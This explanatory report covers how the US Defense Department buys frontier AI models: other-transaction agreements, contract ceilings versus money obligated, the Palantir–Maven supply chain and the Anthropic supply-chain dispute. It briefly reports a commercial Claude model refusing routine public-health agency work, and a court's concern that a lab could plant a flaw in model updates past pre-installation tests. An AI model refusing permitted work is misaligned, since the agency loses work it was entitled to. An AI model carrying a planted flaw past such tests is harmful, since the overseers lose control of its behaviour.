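# How defence departments buy frontier AI, and how the buying shapes policy

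## What the military is buying, and from whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its maker trains it on huge collections of text, images and computer code. The same model can summarise a report, translate a message, write software or, with access to other programs, carry out a string of tasks with little supervision. A handful of commercial companies, known as AI labs, make these models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX.

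Armed forces buy from these companies for both office work and operations. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for the US Congress, Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude in the US Department of Defense (DOD) and the national security agencies. The public record of such purchases is fullest for DOD, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.

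The Pentagon buys access to frontier models and does not train its own. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), called this a "commercial-first approach" when it announced agreements with four labs, and it wanted the companies' engineers as well as their software. Cost is a large part of the reason for buying. Anthropic's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, and a lab spends that kind of income on researchers and computing for the next model. A government that wanted its own would have to match that spending for every new generation. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was arguing for buying from several labs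 at once, but such rapid change is an even stronger argument against building a model in-house. Buying makes the Pentagon dependent on its suppliers, and Michael conceded that it had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model".

### How an AI lab differs from an arms maker

A frontier model is usually on sale to the public before the military asks for it, whereas a bomber is built after a government orders it, writes the specification, pays for the design and waits years for delivery. Much of what the military pays for with a frontier model is adaptation and a secure place to run it. Under its July 2025 agreement with CDAO, Anthropic agreed to look for useful applications with DOD staff and to build prototypes tuned on DOD data. The company also makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The commercial version of Claude can refuse work that a government agency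 considers routine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into such refusals in 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against DOD.

Labs release new models every few months, but the military gets the improvements late. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and the copy on a military network stays as it was when it was installed. The district court treated it as undisputed that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own. An improvement requires a whole new model, which the cloud companies and DOD test before it goes into operational use. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work, in August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets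 its own ChatGPT today*). Officials had promised in December 2025 to add it soon.

Most of a lab's customers are civilians, so it can afford to lose the military's own orders in a way that a submarine builder cannot. Anthropic's agreement with CDAO allowed for at most $200 million over two years. Harris and Cho compare that sum with the company's revenue, which was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026 and more than $47 billion a year in May. If DOD had spent the full amount, $100 million a year would have been 0.7 percent of the February rate and 0.2 percent of the May rate. The military's true share of revenue was higher, because the comparison leaves out whatever Anthropic earned through other firms' defence contracts.

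AI labs also restrict how customers may use their models. A lab's usage policy applies to everyone who signs up, though governments sometimes negotiate their own versions. Anthropic's version for DOD permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told senators in April 2026 that this was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to the Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department in January that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail. That makes the weapons limit closer to a maximum speed set by an aircraft maker because it can't vouch for the wings beyond it. The surveillance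 limit fits this comparison less well, because Anthropic also argued that existing law had not caught up with what AI can do with citizens' data.

An earlier dispute of this sort concerned Project Maven, a DOD programme begun in 2017 that used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. Google was one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Google kept working until the contract expired, and DOD carried on with other firms. Maven was then a specialised tool for analysing images, but its successor became one of the main ways for military users to get general-purpose models.

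### From a user's request to the model and back

Soldiers and analysts rarely deal with an AI lab directly. Suppose that in 2025 an analyst at a US regional command wanted a summary of a week's reports about a port. She would have opened the Maven Smart System, which displays military data on a digital map. Every combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven's maker, Palantir, is an integrator, a company that builds another company's model into the software the military uses. Palantir's software would have gathered the relevant reports and sent them with her question to a copy of Claude.

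That copy ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic and Palantir had announced the arrangement with AWS in November 2024. It operated at Impact Level 6 (IL6), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector*. IL6 is the level on DOD's data-sensitivity scale that covers secret information. The model's answer would have returned to the analyst through Palantir's software.

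The district court found that Anthropic's role ended once it had delivered the model, and that it could not read DOD's prompts, alter the deployed copy or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not interfere with the model. The usage policy was therefore a written commitment that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

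The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model after delivery, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, still found that the company keeps some influence over it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. How serious that risk is depends on whether the tests before each installation would catch a flaw the company had planted. The district court had said that the government's file gave no reason to think those tests would fail.

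Palantir held the main Maven contracts, which were with the Army. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) reports a $480 million contract over five years from 2024, an expansion of roughly $100 million later that year, and an amendment worth up to $795 million in 2025. CDAO paid for the licences. Anthropic supplied Claude to the platform companies, which accepted its usage policy for DOD work. The policy's limits on surveillance and weapons therefore reached the military indirectly, through those companies' terms with Anthropic. Anthropic also had a separate $200 million agreement directly with CDAO.

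Because the layers are separate, the military can keep the software and change the model. Michael said in September 2026 that, after the break with Anthropic, all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, and that Maven's users were now working with ChatGPT and Grok. About 90 percent of all classified work had moved by then. DOD had given its offices 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products, so the remainder was slightly late.

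Models reach unclassified users by a shorter route, through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. All three are approved for IL5, the highest level for unclassified data. The portal is open to more than three million people, and almost 1.7 million had used it by July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

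Military users get a more limited product than civilians do. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect a model to an inbox. But DOD had said in May that the portal's users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the department was counting much simpler tools as agents.

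On 1 May 2026, DOD announced agreements with eight companies at different layers of the AI supply chain, covering its secret networks and IL7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies, which is a loose use of the term. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter mainly for the computers that run models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The chipmaker Nvidia offers open models, which a buyer can inspect and modify, and the start-up Reflection AI had not yet released a model. The announcement is better evidence of who may supply the classified networks than of what the military has bought, because some of the eight were still settling the details of their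 contracts, as a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and DOD did not disclose what it would pay.

### The offices that buy

CDAO is responsible for speeding up the use of data and AI across DOD, and it can sign agreements itself. In July 2025 it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, as distinct from an obligation, which is money it has legally committed to pay. Anthropic's award was an other-transaction agreement (OTA), a legally binding agreement with negotiated terms that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the ordinary rulebook for US government contracts. Classified work also requires a clearance, a government decision that a person or company may access classified information. Anthropic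 obtained a Top Secret company clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which DOD set up in Silicon Valley in 2015, helps the military buy commercial technology. In September 2025 it worked with CDAO and the Army Research Lab on a contract that gave every Marine access to the Maven Smart System, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

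The armed services have their own budgets and contracting offices, and one service sometimes buys for the rest. The Army held the Maven contracts and has an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years with Palantir for data and software. The Army's workspace for language models, which runs on software from Ask Sage, also served the regional commands and the Joint Staff.

Intelligence agencies' purchases are harder to follow because the agencies publish little about them. Several of these agencies are part of DOD, so their buying is also hard to separate from the military's. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, shared Maven with CDAO from 2022, and a March 2026 memo ordered oversight of the Maven Smart System to pass to CDAO alone, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The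 National Security Agency, also part of DOD, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, while the department was removing the company's products from its systems.

With so many buyers and middlemen, no single public list shows what the military spends on a given lab. Harris and Cho found just one contract with Anthropic in the government's spending database, an award of $18,960 from the State Department.

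### Main events, 2018 to 2026

- June 2018: Google tells its staff that it will not renew its Project Maven contract.
- June 2024: Anthropic states that it is the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks.
- November 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announce that they will offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies.
- July 2025: CDAO announces its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
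- December 2025: DOD opens GenAI.mil.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk, after it refuses to drop its last two limits on use.
- 1 May 2026: DOD announces the eight agreements for classified networks.
- 27 August 2026: The district court in California rules for Anthropic and strikes down one of two supply-chain risk designations.
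- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation, which rests on a different law, by two votes to one.
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case; the government opposes the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported.

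## How an other-transaction agreement works

CDAO's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are both other transactions, a type of agreement that US law treats separately from procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Congress first let DOD use them in 1989, only for research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's office for breakthrough technology. Over the following decades, Congress made this authority permanent, extended it to the whole department and expanded it to cover prototypes and production, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

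The authority is now in three sections of US law, 10 U.S.C. 4021 to 4023. Section 4021 covers research, section 4022 covers prototypes and any follow-on production, and section 4023 is a related power to buy things for experiments. OpenAI's agreement is for a prototype, so section 4022 matters most for frontier AI.

The legal meaning of "prototype" is broad. The definition in Section 4022 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, includes proofs of concept, business processes and any "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A finished commercial product like ChatGPT can therefore qualify, provided that DOD is trying out a military use for it. Congress added this definition to the statute in 2022. Before then, DOD relied on similar wording in its own guidance.

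### From open call to award

GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a ruling on a disputed cloud-computing purchase, describes in unusual detail how one of these agreements came about. The customer was U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies around the world. Damage to some of its servers had led the command to consider moving its software to the cloud, but much of that software was too old to transfer automatically.

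The Defense Innovation Unit ran the open call. In 2016 it had published a commercial solutions opening, a standing invitation under which it posts problems for companies to solve. In March 2017 it posted a short problem statement, open for less than two weeks, that combined the command's needs with those of two other DOD offices. Twenty-one companies sent written pitches. The evaluators compared each pitch with the problem statement and did not rank the pitches against each other. They invited five companies to present. Four did, and two advanced to the next round.

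The two sides then negotiated. Under an OTA they start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper", with no compulsory clauses. Officials worked with one of the finalists, REAN Cloud, on the request for REAN's own proposal. REAN sent the proposal three days late and its price more than three weeks late, and the officials accepted both. An Army contracting office signed the agreement on 23 May, 74 days after the call opened. REAN was to move six applications within six months for $2.4 million.

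Once the work is done, DOD decides whether the prototype has succeeded, and Section 4022 sets no other test of success. If DOD decides that it has, and if it originally chose the company competitively, it may give that company the production work without a second competition. The production award can be another OTA or a standard contract. Officials in two programmes told GAO that skipping the second competition was the main benefit of this route.

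Much less is public about how CDAO chose OpenAI. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, lists the award as competed but does not give the number of bidders.

### How a giant company can be "nontraditional"

DOD may sign a prototype OTA only if the project meets at least one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
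- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OTA, because it allows an arrangement, or brings in new suppliers, in a way that a contract could not.

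A company of any size can be nontraditional. The status depends on the Cost Accounting Standards, which are federal rules on how a contractor measures its costs and charges them to government work. The law firm PilieroMazza explains that a company qualifies if it is not performing a contract under the standards and has not done so in the past year. For OTAs, only work under the full version of the standards counts against it. Commercial products sold at a fixed price are exempt, so a company can sell the government a lot of commercial software and remain nontraditional. GAO lists Microsoft and the drug maker AstraZeneca as nontraditional, and both were among the ten largest recipients of DOD's OTA money between 2021 and 2024. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's agreement lists significant nontraditional participation and also describes OpenAI as a large business.

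An established arms maker can also receive an OTA if a nontraditional partner does a significant part of the work. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon were all in the same top ten.

Congress considered loosening the definition of a nontraditional contractor in its defence policy act for 2026. Washington Technology's *NDAA would let large contractors keep ‘non-traditional’ status indefinitely* (2025) describes a Senate proposal under which a company with billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts could have stayed nontraditional, as long as certain research costs it charged to defence work remained below $1.1 million. Negotiators removed the proposal from the final act, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025). However, the act raised the contract value below which the Cost Accounting Standards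 do not apply at all from $2.5 million to $35 million, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Fewer contracts will now fall under the standards, so more companies should qualify as nontraditional.

### Which rules fall away and which remain

An OTA is exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards as well as the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so a lab does not have to redo its accounts to meet government requirements. The parties also negotiate who may use and alter data and software, instead of relying on the ready-made clauses in standard defence contracts.

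In August 2025, DOD issued a guide on the intellectual property rights it should seek in AI systems. According to *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal analysis of the guide, DOD was concerned that it might be unable to maintain or upgrade a system without the original supplier. A lab has strong reasons to refuse such rights in a frontier model, since the model is most of what it has to sell. Which rights DOD gets depends on bargaining power and on how many other labs offer something as good.

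Some less obvious duties disappear too. Trope points out that a contractor under the standard rules must keep working while a dispute with the government is pending, and that officials record its performance in a database that later buyers consult. In an OTA, the duty to keep working during a dispute applies only if the parties negotiate it, which could help a company that objects to what its customer is doing.

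OTAs also avoid most bid protests. A bid protest is a formal challenge by a company that lost a competition or was never able to compete, and GAO decides many of them. GAO does not generally review OTA awards, because they are not procurement contracts. It will only consider whether the agency had the legal authority to use an OTA as it did. GAO would dismiss an AI company's complaint that CDAO had scored its pitch unfairly, but the company could argue that CDAO had skipped a competition the law required.

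The remaining rules are fairly limited. DOD must use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", and the ethics rules for federal procurement still apply. An agreement that pays more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records for up to three years after the last payment. But a company is exempt if it has had no other agreement with government audit access in the previous year. The companies most likely to be exempt are those new to government work, which OTAs are partly meant to attract. The head of the contracting office can also waive the audit requirement in the public interest, after telling Congress and GAO why.

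### Who has to approve a $200 million agreement

The level of approval depends on the expected cost, including all options:

| Type of agreement | Expected cost | Who must approve in writing | When Congress must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | No notice required |
| Prototype | Over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | At least 30 days before |
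| Follow-on production | Over $100 million | A senior official named in the statute | At the time of the award |

DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency are exceptions, since their own directors approve prototypes of either size.

CDAO announced a ceiling of $200 million for each of its four awards, which puts each agreement in the lowest of these tiers. The approving official must find that the project meets one of the four conditions and that an OTA is essential to its success. Because the limits apply to each agreement separately, four prototype agreements of $200 million each do not require the notice to Congress that a single $800 million agreement would.

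Until December 2024 a prototype in this tier needed the approval of the senior procurement executive. Congress then moved the decision down to the head of the contracting activity, as the law blog Inside Government Contracts noted at the time. The 2026 defence act left the thresholds at $100 million and $500 million. Its only change to section 4022 was to correct the spelling of "Undersecretary", according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, an unofficial copy of the law updated in September 2026.

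### Why the Oracle protest succeeded

In February 2018, eight months after REAN's $2.4 million prototype agreement, the Army gave the company a production OTA worth up to $950 million. The government had estimated the cost at about $117 million the previous December. Other parts of DOD could also place orders under the agreement. Oracle, a software company that wanted to compete for such work, protested on 20 February. DOD soon cut the ceiling to $65 million and restricted the agreement to Transportation Command, but the protest continued.

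GAO rejected the Army's argument that Oracle had no standing to complain because it had never sent in a pitch. The problem statement had included a request for mapping and data-analysis tools that Transportation Command did not want, and it had allowed for servers on DOD premises when the command wanted only a commercial cloud. The only hint of a production deal was a passing reference to "possible follow-on production" in the general invitation of 2016. Oracle could reasonably say it would have competed if it had known what was actually on offer.

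Oracle also argued that moving software to a commercial cloud was ordinary business and could not be a prototype. GAO rejected this argument. Neither side could name a part of DOD that had managed this kind of automated migration before, so GAO counted the work as a pilot or test under DOD's guidance. The AI labs' agreements are easier to defend on this point because the broad definition of a prototype is now in the statute.

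The production agreement failed because the Army had not met two of the conditions for skipping competition. The law let DOD award follow-on production without competition only if the prototype agreement provided for it, and REAN's did not mention it. The Army pointed to a mention in the 2016 invitation, but GAO replied that this could not count because an invitation is not a transaction anybody has entered into.

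REAN had also not finished the prototype. In August 2017 the Army had modified the agreement to add moving "enclaves", or whole groups of connected systems, which raised the agreement's value to about $9 million. That work was still under way when the Army signed the production agreement. The Army said it was buying only the capabilities that REAN had already demonstrated. GAO held that the added work was now part of the prototype project, and that REAN had to complete the whole project before the Army could award a production agreement. GAO recommended that the Army end the production agreement and then hold a competition, justify an award without one, or check whether its OTA powers offered another lawful route.

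Congress has since loosened the rules on follow-on production. A 2022 amendment allows a production award without competition even if the request for proposals did not mention follow-on production. A 2024 amendment allows one or more separate production awards "with respect to" a prototype agreement. A lawyer could argue that this wording covers a prototype agreement with no follow-on clause, like REAN's. Inside Government Contracts reads it more narrowly, to mean that a prototype agreement may provide for follow-on production and DOD may then split that production into several awards. On that reading, the Army would still lose because REAN's agreement had no such clause. Congress has also clarified that one finished prototype within a consortium, a group of organisations that share an umbrella agreement, can go into production while the group's other projects continue. A company must still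 complete its own prototype project first.

### Turning an AI prototype into a production purchase

The Oracle ruling means that DOD has to prepare for production when it signs a prototype agreement with an AI lab. It needs to have chosen the lab competitively, and the safe course is to include a clause on follow-on production. The project must also be narrow enough to finish. This is difficult with frontier AI because a lab may release several new models during a two-year agreement, and both sides will be tempted to add each one by modifying the agreement. Each addition postpones the project's completion. DOD could avoid this by putting new work into a separate agreement or by giving each prototype its own test of completion.

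DOD has extended OpenAI's agreement from June 2026 to June 2027, according to HigherGov. If the extra year includes more prototype work, GAO's reasoning suggests that OpenAI must finish that too before DOD can make a production award without competition. A production award above $100 million would also need approval from a senior official listed in the statute. The list includes Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, but not the head of CDAO.

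It is still unclear whether any lab's prototype has become a production purchase. The HigherGov entry for OpenAI, last modified on 31 March 2026, still classed the agreement as a prototype and showed no production award. Anthropic is an unlikely candidate after its break with the department. The lack of a listed production award is weak evidence, however, because DOD can also buy the production version through a standard contract, and GAO found that DOD cannot reliably trace such contracts back to the prototypes.

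DOD can also use a product without a production award. The Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites in successive batches, plans to deliver two of its programmes entirely through prototype OTAs, with more than 100 satellites in orbit by 2026. In principle, a lab could supply a working model this way, with each new version treated as another prototype.

Under the 2026 defence act, a company that wins an award for a commercial product through an openly competed commercial solutions opening can now receive a follow-on production contract without competing again, and the awards can be OTAs, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026).

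### The push for OTAs since 2025

On 6 March 2025 Hegseth made commercial solutions openings and OTAs the default for programmes on DOD's software pathway, a set of procedures for developing software in short cycles. His memo, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (Department of Defense, 2025), also made that pathway the preferred one for all software development in weapons and business systems. It applied to programmes still in the planning phase. Hegseth barred the armed services and defence agencies from adding restrictions beyond what the law requires.

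President Trump extended the preference a month later. The White House's *Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an executive order of 9 April, required DOD to draw up a reform plan with a first preference for commercial products and a general preference for OTAs. DOD was to apply these preferences to pending purchases immediately, where appropriate and lawful. The order also called for procurement staff's performance reviews to be based partly on whether they considered commercial products and faster procedures first.

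A 2017 law had already told the secretary of defense to establish a preference for OTAs in research and prototyping, in circumstances the secretary thought appropriate. Hegseth's memo went further by limiting individual officials' choice. GAO notes that contracting officers can otherwise pick whichever kind of agreement they think suits the purchase. Albon's *In the wake of Hegseth’s software memo, experts eye further change* reports that military officials and executives greeted the memo with both optimism and anxiety, and that some wanted broader changes to how the Pentagon develops, tests and pays for software.

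OpenAI's agreement began on 16 June 2025, after both documents. They probably helped make an OTA the obvious choice, but CDAO did not need them because section 4022 already allowed it to use one.

### Speed and new suppliers against cost and accountability

The best evidence on how OTAs turn out is GAO's September 2025 audit, which covered DOD's use of OTAs as its annual spending on them passed $18 billion. GAO looked closely at 18 weapon programmes that had used prototype OTAs. Ten had switched to standard contracts for further development and production, or planned to. Two planned to use the special follow-on authority, two satellite programmes would stay with prototype OTAs, and four had no settled path, including a howitzer project that the Army had already cancelled.

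Officials who had used OTAs liked them for early work, when they could define the work together with the company, but preferred standard contracts for production. At that stage they wanted a clearer view of the contractor's costs and less risk of overpaying, and their staff knew the standard contracts better. But GAO did not choose the programmes to represent all OTAs. They came from Army air and missile defence, Army long-range weapons and military space, where production means building a lot of hardware.

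One of the two programmes planning to use the follow-on authority, a Space Force command-and-control system for missile-warning satellites, is a better comparison for AI because it is mostly software. Programme officials thought a smaller software project suited the follow-on route better than hardware would. They also estimated that the OTA had cut two or three months from a selection process that normally takes five. That saving matters for AI because labs replace their models every few months.

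Supporters of OTAs cite this kind of speed and say the agreements attract companies that would otherwise avoid defence work. A contracting official at the Space Development Agency told GAO that its OTAs, which resembled commercial contracts, had brought in suppliers that would not have worked with the agency otherwise. The argument is plausible for AI labs too, since they have little reason to adopt government accounting for a small share of their revenue. But the officials who make it chose OTAs themselves, and GAO had no matched set of standard contracts to compare the OTAs with.

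The department's figures on new suppliers are also weak. About 94 percent of OTA money from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements reported to have significant nontraditional participation. DOD could not tell GAO how much of that money reached nontraditional companies, because a project's full value is counted even if the nontraditional company is only a subcontractor.

Two large production OTAs show that flexible terms do not prevent failure. The Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years for augmented-reality headsets, then scaled it back after problems with the hardware and software. It had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025 and planned a new competition. DOD also used OTAs for a background-check computer system, which was due to be fully deployed in 2019 but was repeatedly delayed. Standard contracts have produced similar failures, so neither case proves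 that the OTA was to blame. GAO attributed the howitzer's cancellation mainly to immature technology. DOD officials told GAO that a well-written OTA cannot make up for a badly planned purchase.

DOD can't say how often its prototypes lead to something the armed forces use, because it has no systematic way of tracking the standard production contracts that grow out of them. It tracks production OTAs in the federal procurement database, but compiles a list of the standard contracts by hand for an annual report to Congress. GAO checked the 48 contracts that DOD had listed for fiscal year 2023 and found that only seven were standard production contracts that grew out of prototypes. Most of the rest were OTAs. DOD agreed to GAO's recommendation to build a proper tracking system.

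The objection about cost is weaker for frontier AI than for missiles when DOD buys ordinary access to a model, because DOD can compare the price with the lab's public prices. Those prices are much less useful for custom military work, where a standard contract might have required the lab to disclose its costs.

Accountability is the more serious concern with AI. Anyone can look up the clauses of a standard contract in the regulations, but the terms of an OTA may appear only in the agreement. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Secrecy about a rifle sight contract mostly hides the price, but an agreement with an AI lab may also determine what the military can use the model for, which is a question of public policy.

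One provision in Congress's defence policy bills for 2027 would require DOD to report OTAs publicly in the same way as other contracts. Another would make performance, speed and fit with military needs the criteria for choosing prototype projects (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Congress had not passed the act by 17 November 2026 (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). The reporting requirement would make it easier to see who received an OTA and for how much, but it would not by itself make the negotiated terms public.

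## Contract ceilings and what is actually spent

CDAO's 2025 agreements with the AI labs each have a ceiling of $200 million, and news reports usually describe them as $200 million contracts. When CDAO signed the agreements, it committed just under $2 million to each company, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

DOD does not have to spend anything close to a contract's ceiling. It can obligate only money that Congress has already provided, and it usually pays after the company has delivered something.

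OpenAI's agreement, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, had a ceiling of $200,000,000, and DOD obligated $1,999,998 at the start, according to the June 2025 announcement that HigherGov reproduces. The obligated amount was the most OpenAI could earn for the first round of work, and it came from DOD's research and testing budget. DOD could later order further work worth up to the remaining $198,000,002, but it did not have to. HigherGov lists obligations but not payments, so it is unclear how much of the first $2 million OpenAI has received.

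### The same amount for each lab

The other three awards appear in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a daily list of new contracts. HigherGov's entries for the agreements give some idea of later changes: *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase LLC, the company that signed for xAI.

| Lab | Ceiling | Obligated at award | Obligated in latest entry | Date of latest entry |
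|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | about $2.0 million | March 2026 |
| Google | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | about $2.0 million | August 2025 |
| xAI (AIQ Phase) | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | about $2.0 million | August 2025 |

Together the four labs started with just under $8 million, out of a possible $800 million. Each started with the same amount, to the dollar, which suggests that CDAO divided a starting budget evenly rather than pricing each company's work separately.

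DOD's contract list includes AIQ Phase but not xAI, and AIQ Phase must be xAI's contracting company. On the same day, CDAO named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the recipients of its four awards. OpenAI already had its agreement from June, and the list includes Anthropic and Google under their own names, which leaves only xAI to match with AIQ Phase. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI also announced its own award that Monday. An anonymous research site adds that AIQ Phase registered with the government at an xAI office address in Palo Alto. The registration codes in the site's profile, Ithildin's *xAI*, match HigherGov's. The site is a weak source and gives confused dates for the registration, but the identification does not depend on it.

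HigherGov's entries for Google, Anthropic and xAI date from a month after the awards, so they are poor evidence of what DOD spent later. OpenAI's entry is more useful because it shows that by 31 March 2026, even with the one-year extension, the agreement's recorded value had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999.

The work had grown much more than that. OpenAI signed an expanded version of the agreement on 6 February 2026 and another on 27 February, which opened classified networks to its models, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Biddle found that later versions of the companies' contracts listed additional deliverables, but the government had blacked out the descriptions. DOD may have paid for OpenAI's extra work from another budget, or recorded the payment in the database late. OpenAI may also have done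 some of the work at its own expense in the hope of larger orders. The public figures fit any of these explanations.

HigherGov also lists the potential value of OpenAI's whole agreement as $1,999,999 and classes it as fully funded. This makes the agreement look like a small purchase with no more money to come, whereas the press release gives a figure a hundred times larger.

### Why agencies set high ceilings

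Congress mostly funds DOD a year at a time, but a technology project can last several years. A ceiling lets officials plan spending before they have the money. It also lets them add work by amending an existing agreement, which is quicker than holding another competition and negotiating new terms. This is especially useful for frontier AI, because nobody in mid-2025 could have specified what the military would want from the models of 2027.

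Officials have reason to set ceilings high, because a ceiling that is too low causes delay and the unspent part of a high one costs the government nothing directly. They also have some reason for restraint, since an expected cost above $500 million would have required more senior approval and advance notice to Congress.

Agencies across the government show the same preference for flexibility. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions. Most of the potential value was in contracts that price each order separately. They think this is probably because agencies want to experiment while working out what they need.

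For DOD, a ceiling works like an option to buy. With four equal ceilings, CDAO could direct later orders to whichever lab had the best model, without promising any of them a second order. Even the $800 million total depended on CDAO exercising all its options, as Breaking Defense reported at the time in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

The company is guaranteed only the obligated amount, but the contract also puts it in a better position to win more work and gives it a large figure to announce. OpenAI and xAI both used their awards to launch government business units. A lab might also rely on the ceiling when deciding to hire staff with security clearances or pay for secure systems, and it would bear the loss if the orders did not come.

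High ceilings can mislead the public, too. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported in July 2025 that DOD was going to spend almost $1 billion on the four companies, when DOD had committed less than $8 million.

### The Army's headset agreement

Spending can fall far short of a contract's ceiling, as it did in the Army's troubled headset agreement with Microsoft. By April 2025, the Army had committed $1.4 billion, only 6 percent of the original $21.9 billion ceiling. It later reassigned the work to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice.

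Microsoft had a production agreement and still never received most of the money allowed under its ceiling. The labs have only prototype agreements, so they have even less reason to treat their ceilings as future income. A programme can still be expensive when it falls far short of its ceiling. Microsoft's $1.4 billion is about 175 times the initial commitments to the four labs combined.

The headset's ceiling still affects estimates of military AI spending. Toh and Ayoub calculate from spending forecasts that AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. Their first example is the Microsoft headset agreement, worth up to $22 billion, although they also report that it did not produce an effective prototype. Adding up ceilings in this way counts money that DOD has already decided not to spend.

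### How the awards compare with other defence spending

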